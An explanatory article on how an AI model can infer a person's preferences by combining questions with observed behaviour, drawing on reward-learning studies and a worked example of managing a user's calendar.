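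The formula covers some surprising evidence. If a robot enters a house and finds a spotless carpet beside a well-worn path, it can infer that the residents avoid walking on the carpet, though it never saw them do so. The formula can also correct a literal reading of feedback. Studies cited by Jeon and colleagues found that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does compared with what they expected, so a thumbs-down may mean "worse than I expected" rather than "bad".

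Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that unstated options are risky because the learner may misjudge which options the person had, as the assistant did when Anna's booking site left out trains.

If the pieces of evidence are independent once the reward function is known, the learner multiplies their probabilities. In the earlier example, two reward functions are equally likely. A direct flight is worth 1 more to Anna than a flight with a change under the first function, and 1 less under the second. She says she would choose the direct flight, and the assistant sets β at 2 for careful answers, so the odds become 7.4 to 1 in favour of the first function. Then she books a flight with a change. With β at 0.5 for hurried bookings, the odds fall to 4.5 to 1. If the assistant had set β at 2 for both, the booking would have cancelled out her answer.

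Ten such bookings would outweigh the answer even at the lower β, leaving odds of 20 to 1 for the second function. That is reasonable if Anna made ten separate decisions. If the website always put the cheapest flight first and she clicked on it out of habit, the ten bookings have a common cause and should count for much less. A log contains far more entries than a questionnaire, so an assistant that wrongly treats the log's entries as independent will nearly always favor the log over her answers.

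### Experiments with demonstrations and comparisons

Most experiments that combine asking and observing involve robots and *demonstrations*, in which a person performs a task to show how it should be done. The researchers choose the task, and the person knows they are teaching, so these experiments provide only indirect evidence about records of ordinary life.

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, used demonstrations to form a prior over reward functions and then asked comparison questions to refine it. In their first tests, with simulated users, one demonstration and ten comparisons did as well as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in landing a spacecraft and 20 in reaching with a robot arm. On the arm, where good demonstrations are hard to give, starting with three demonstrations worked less well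 than starting with one.

Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each used one system that learned from five demonstrations and another that learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged that the robot did the task better when trained on both kinds of evidence, and they preferred that system. Many had struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard, which put the demonstration-only system at a disadvantage it would not have with a task that is easy to demonstrate, such as Anna's flight booking.

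In several cases, the robot trained only on demonstrations also learned to put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. When the researchers moved the obstacle closer, it didn't try to reach the goal. An assistant could develop the same problem. The problem was much smaller with the combined method, though participants didn't find that method easier to use. They had to wait about 45 seconds for the system to generate each question.

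A follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), describes demonstrations as informative but imprecise, and comparisons as a way to isolate what remains ambiguous. In the environments they tested, Jeon and colleagues also found that it was best to ask for demonstrations first and comparisons later.

But this order depends on how reliable the person is. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that demonstrations give more information when people make few errors, while comparisons give more when they make many. A careless demonstrator can do a huge number of things that reveal little, whereas a comparison can leave out the uninformative options.

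They mainly asked whether a learner should estimate a separate β for each source instead of using a standard value of 1. In simulations with very noisy feedback, estimating β greatly reduced regret. Setting it too high did more harm than setting it too low. If Anna never errs, no other reward function fits her choices better than her true one, whatever positive β the assistant assumes. If she makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under her true function falls exponentially as β rises, so an assistant that sets β too high may discard the right function.

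Estimating β even helped with some systematic biases, such as short-sightedness, but not when simulated people were too optimistic about what would happen. Optimism pushes choices in a particular direction, and a single error rate can't describe that.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions in a navigation game. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. Estimating β improved learning from demonstrations and did not worsen learning from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the learner chose which kind of feedback to request.

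To estimate β, the researchers told people which reward function to pursue and measured how well they did. The assistant could similarly ask Anna to book trips for an imaginary traveller whose priorities it gives her. However, she may be more careful with this exercise than with her own bookings late at night. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that how to estimate β in practice is still an open question.

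*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared how much different kinds of feedback narrow the set of possible reward functions. With five items of each kind, demonstrations narrowed it most, since each one ranks a course of action above many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it most, because they can cover any pair of courses of events, including pairs that nobody would demonstrate.

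Even unlimited feedback from a single environment left some ambiguity, in line with the theorem on complementary data. Larian and colleagues therefore had their algorithm pick a varied set of environments and then choose the feedback within them. With the same amount of feedback, the functions it learned had substantially lower regret in new environments than those learned from evenly spread feedback.

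Using the sources one after the other can also lose information. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) points out that training a model on demonstrations and then adjusting it with comparisons may erase what only the demonstrations showed. If Anna's bookings show that she avoids a certain airport, the assistant should still avoid it after asking her questions that don't mention it.

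Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use the demonstrations to decide what to ask. In their example, someone shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee and keeps it well away from a laptop, but pays little attention to how close it comes to a person. The robot sorts the features of the task into three groups and treats each differently:

- It keeps what it learned about features that the demonstrations handled consistently, such as the distance to the laptop.
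- It discards what it learned about relevant features that the demonstrations handled poorly, such as the distance to the person, and treats all weights on them as equally likely.
- It assumes that irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple on the table, have weights near zero. A language model judges which features are irrelevant.

When the robot then chooses the most informative question, it automatically asks about the second group. It also tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks them to focus on those. In two simulated tasks, each starting from ten demonstrations, the new prior improved on the standard method by up to 30.8 per cent when the robot asked few questions. In a study with people, the prior and the explanations each improved learning significantly, and they worked better together.

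Each step has a weakness. If the language model wrongly labels a feature irrelevant, the robot is unlikely to ask about it. The robot also interprets the answer as if the person ignored every feature its explanation left out. If Anna's assistant asks her to think only about departure times and she still considers the price, the assistant will misread her choice.

### Corrections across many tasks

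Some designs combine features of asking and observing. Lazzati and Metelli describe *policy comparison*, in which a person looks at records of how two others behaved and says whose behaviour they prefer. The assistant could show Anna a year of trips by each of two colleagues and ask whose way of travelling she would prefer it to follow. Anna would be judging real behaviour, though it would be her colleagues' rather than her own.

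A correction is another intermediate form. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) distinguishes it from a demonstration because the person improves on imperfect behaviour instead of showing from scratch how to do the task. When Anna reschedules a flight that the assistant booked, she is responding to a real situation in which the assistant needed help.

Amin and colleagues analyse how many corrections a learner could need in *repeated inverse reinforcement learning*. In this setting, a person brings the same underlying values to many tasks, such as getting coffee, driving to work and dealing with co-workers. Each task also has its own goal, which the learner knows. The learner proposes a way of doing each task, and the person corrects it only if the proposal is worse than the best option by more than a tolerance ε.

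The worst case has to allow for tasks that come in any order, even one designed to cause mistakes. Their algorithm handles this as follows:

1. Keep a region that contains every reward function the person might have, shaped like a stretched sphere (an ellipsoid).
2. In each task, do what would be best if the function at the centre of the region were the right one.
3. If the person corrects this, remove every function in the half of the region that the correction counts against. The assistant's choice was best under the central function, but the person's choice was better under the true one, so the cut goes through the centre and leaves the true function inside.
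4. Draw the smallest ellipsoid around what remains, and continue.

Every correction shrinks the region by at least a fixed proportion. The region always contains a small area around the true function, so it can't shrink forever. If the reward function consists of *d* unknown numbers between −1 and 1, the learner makes at most 2*d*(*d* + 1) ln(4√*d*/ε) mistakes, which is on the order of *d*² log(*d*/ε). With a tolerance ε of 0.1, the upper limit is about 100 mistakes for three numbers and 4,400 for twenty. A learner that meets ordinary tasks may make far fewer.

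The guarantee depends on strong assumptions: the person's values stay fixed, they notice every loss larger than ε, their corrections are optimal, and the learner knows what each action leads to. One wrong correction could permanently rule out the true function, as one wrong answer did in the binary search.

The bound limits mistakes but doesn't guarantee that the learner will find the person's values. If every task is the same, one correction may be enough for the learner to copy the right behaviour forever without knowing why it is right. An assistant that books the same trip every week needs nothing more, but it won't know how to choose another trip when the route closes.

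Amin and colleagues also consider a more practical version in which the person demonstrates a single course of action instead of everything they would do. The demonstration should then start from the point where the learner went wrong. For example, if the assistant mishandled a missed connection, Anna should show it what to do after missing the connection. If she starts the whole trip again, she may never miss it.

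### What uncertain decisions reveal

An observer can learn much more from some recorded decisions than from others about how a person weighs one mistake against another. In an example from Laidlaw and Russell, officials decide whether to quarantine a traveller who may have a dangerous disease. If a perfectly accurate test is negative, nobody would quarantine the traveller, so an observer learns nothing from the decision about how an official weighs freedom against public health. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, officials with different priorities may decide differently.

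Their mathematical model covers decisions with two options, one of which later turns out to have been right. Suppose an emergency room doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let *c* be how bad it is to treat someone who isn't having one, and 1 − *c* how bad it is to fail to treat someone who is. The doctor does best by treating whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least *c*. If she treats patients only when that probability is at least 10 per cent, she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment (0.9 against 0.1).

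A learner can find *c* by looking for the probability at which her decisions change. To get within ε of *c* with probability 1 − δ, the learner needs at most ln(2/δ)/(*p*ε) decisions, where *p* measures how common cases near the threshold are. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *p* is 1, and about 74 decisions are enough to get within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the number rises to about 740, and if there are no such cases, no number of decisions is enough.

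These decisions work like standard gambles set by circumstances. Four error-free answers to well-chosen gambles would measure *c* more precisely than the 74 decisions, because the questioner can choose gambles close to the threshold. The decisions may still be the better source if they are already recorded and the doctor would find it hard to say what she would do at 10 per cent.

Laidlaw and Russell also allow for certain kinds of poor decision-making. A rushed doctor may look only at blood pressure and heart rate, but make the best decisions she can from those two measurements. If the learner knows which measurements she uses, it can find *c* about as easily as before. If it doesn't, it can still find *c* under further conditions, but the number of decisions needed can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

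This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because Laidlaw and Russell restrict the planners they consider. They assume that the doctor minimises her expected loss given the information she uses, and that the learner knows the true probabilities. Knowing the true probabilities isn't enough if the person has a different probability in mind, as Anna did when she bought cancellation insurance.

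### A calendar, its logs and ten questions

Suppose Anna now asks the assistant to manage her calendar. The assistant has two years of logs showing every invitation and whether she accepted, declined or moved it. She will also answer ten questions.

Some of her preferences are already clear from the logs. When a client meeting clashed with an internal one, she moved the internal one 40 times out of 42. She declined 58 of 60 optional meetings after five o'clock but usually accepted earlier ones from the same people, so she seems to be avoiding the time rather than the people. The assistant probably doesn't need to ask about either preference. It also shouldn't ask about anything that wouldn't change what it does, such as her favourite length for a type of meeting that always lasts an hour.

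Other matters remain open however long the logs are.

| What the logs show | What they leave open | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| She accepted all 30 meetings before nine, every one with a client in Singapore | Whether she minds early starts or puts up with them for this client | "A colleague can meet at eight or at four. Which would you choose?" |
| She attended her manager's Monday meeting 90 times out of 90 | Whether she finds it useful, since it was compulsory | "If you could read the notes instead, would you still go?" |
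| She skipped optional meetings when the chance that she would be needed was below 20 per cent and went when it was above 40 | Where between these figures her threshold lies | "There is a 30 per cent chance they'll need you. Would you go?" |
| No client meeting has ever clashed with a concert at her daughter's school | What she would do if one did | "Which should I keep, or should I ask you each time?" |

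The third row uses Laidlaw and Russell's idea. The logs already show that, for Anna, missing a meeting where she is needed is between 1.5 and 4 times as bad as sitting through one where she isn't. If she says she would go to a meeting with a 30 per cent chance of being needed, the range narrows to between 2.3 and 4. This relies on the assistant and Anna having roughly the same idea of when she is needed, so the question states the probability.

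The assistant should begin with an open question, such as "What would annoy you most if I got it wrong?", so that the other questions don't influence her answer. The four questions in the table bring the total to five. If she minds early starts, the assistant can use a sixth to find out how much. It should save the other four for conflicts between her answers and the logs, and for situations that neither covers.

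In reply to the open question, Anna says she wants to keep Tuesday mornings free for writing. But according to the logs, other people asked to meet during that time on 36 Tuesdays, and she agreed on 30 of them. If the assistant treats each of the 30 as an independent choice, they will outweigh her answer.

The assistant should first check what her options were. Suppose 22 of the 36 requests came from her manager, whom she can't refuse. The assistant can't learn anything from those 22 about how much she values writing, so it should leave them out. She accepted eight of the other 14 and refused six, so most of the conflict is gone without the assistant asking her another question.

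The remaining eight mornings have at least two explanations. She may value helping colleagues more than her answer suggests, or she may find it hard to say no while someone is waiting. Both fit the logs and her answer, so the assistant uses its seventh question to ask, "You gave up eight writing mornings for colleagues. Would you rather I had offered them the afternoon?" She can recall those mornings, so she has less to imagine than with an invented case. Her reply is still only evidence of what she values, because she may remember the lost mornings more vividly than the help she gave.

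In other conflicts the log may deserve more weight. Suppose Anna says she needs half an hour between meetings, but she has scheduled 200 pairs of meetings back to back and never moved one, though her manager didn't require it and she had free time to space them out. If a mistake would do her little harm, the assistant can follow the log, tell her it is doing so, and add the breaks if she objects.

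The writing mornings matter more to her. If she answers that she would rather have kept them, the assistant can offer colleagues the afternoon first and let her overrule it. This turns the conflict into a series of corrections, as in the repeated tasks that Amin and colleagues analyse, except that the assistant can't assume every correction is right. If she overrules it on seven of the next ten Tuesdays, she may have changed her mind, or she may be giving in to the same pressure as before.

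A few days later, when nobody is waiting for a reply, the assistant can use its eighth question to ask whether she is glad she gave up those mornings. If she is, it should offer them more freely. If she isn't, it should keep protecting them and stop treating what she agrees to under pressure as a reliable guide to what she wants.
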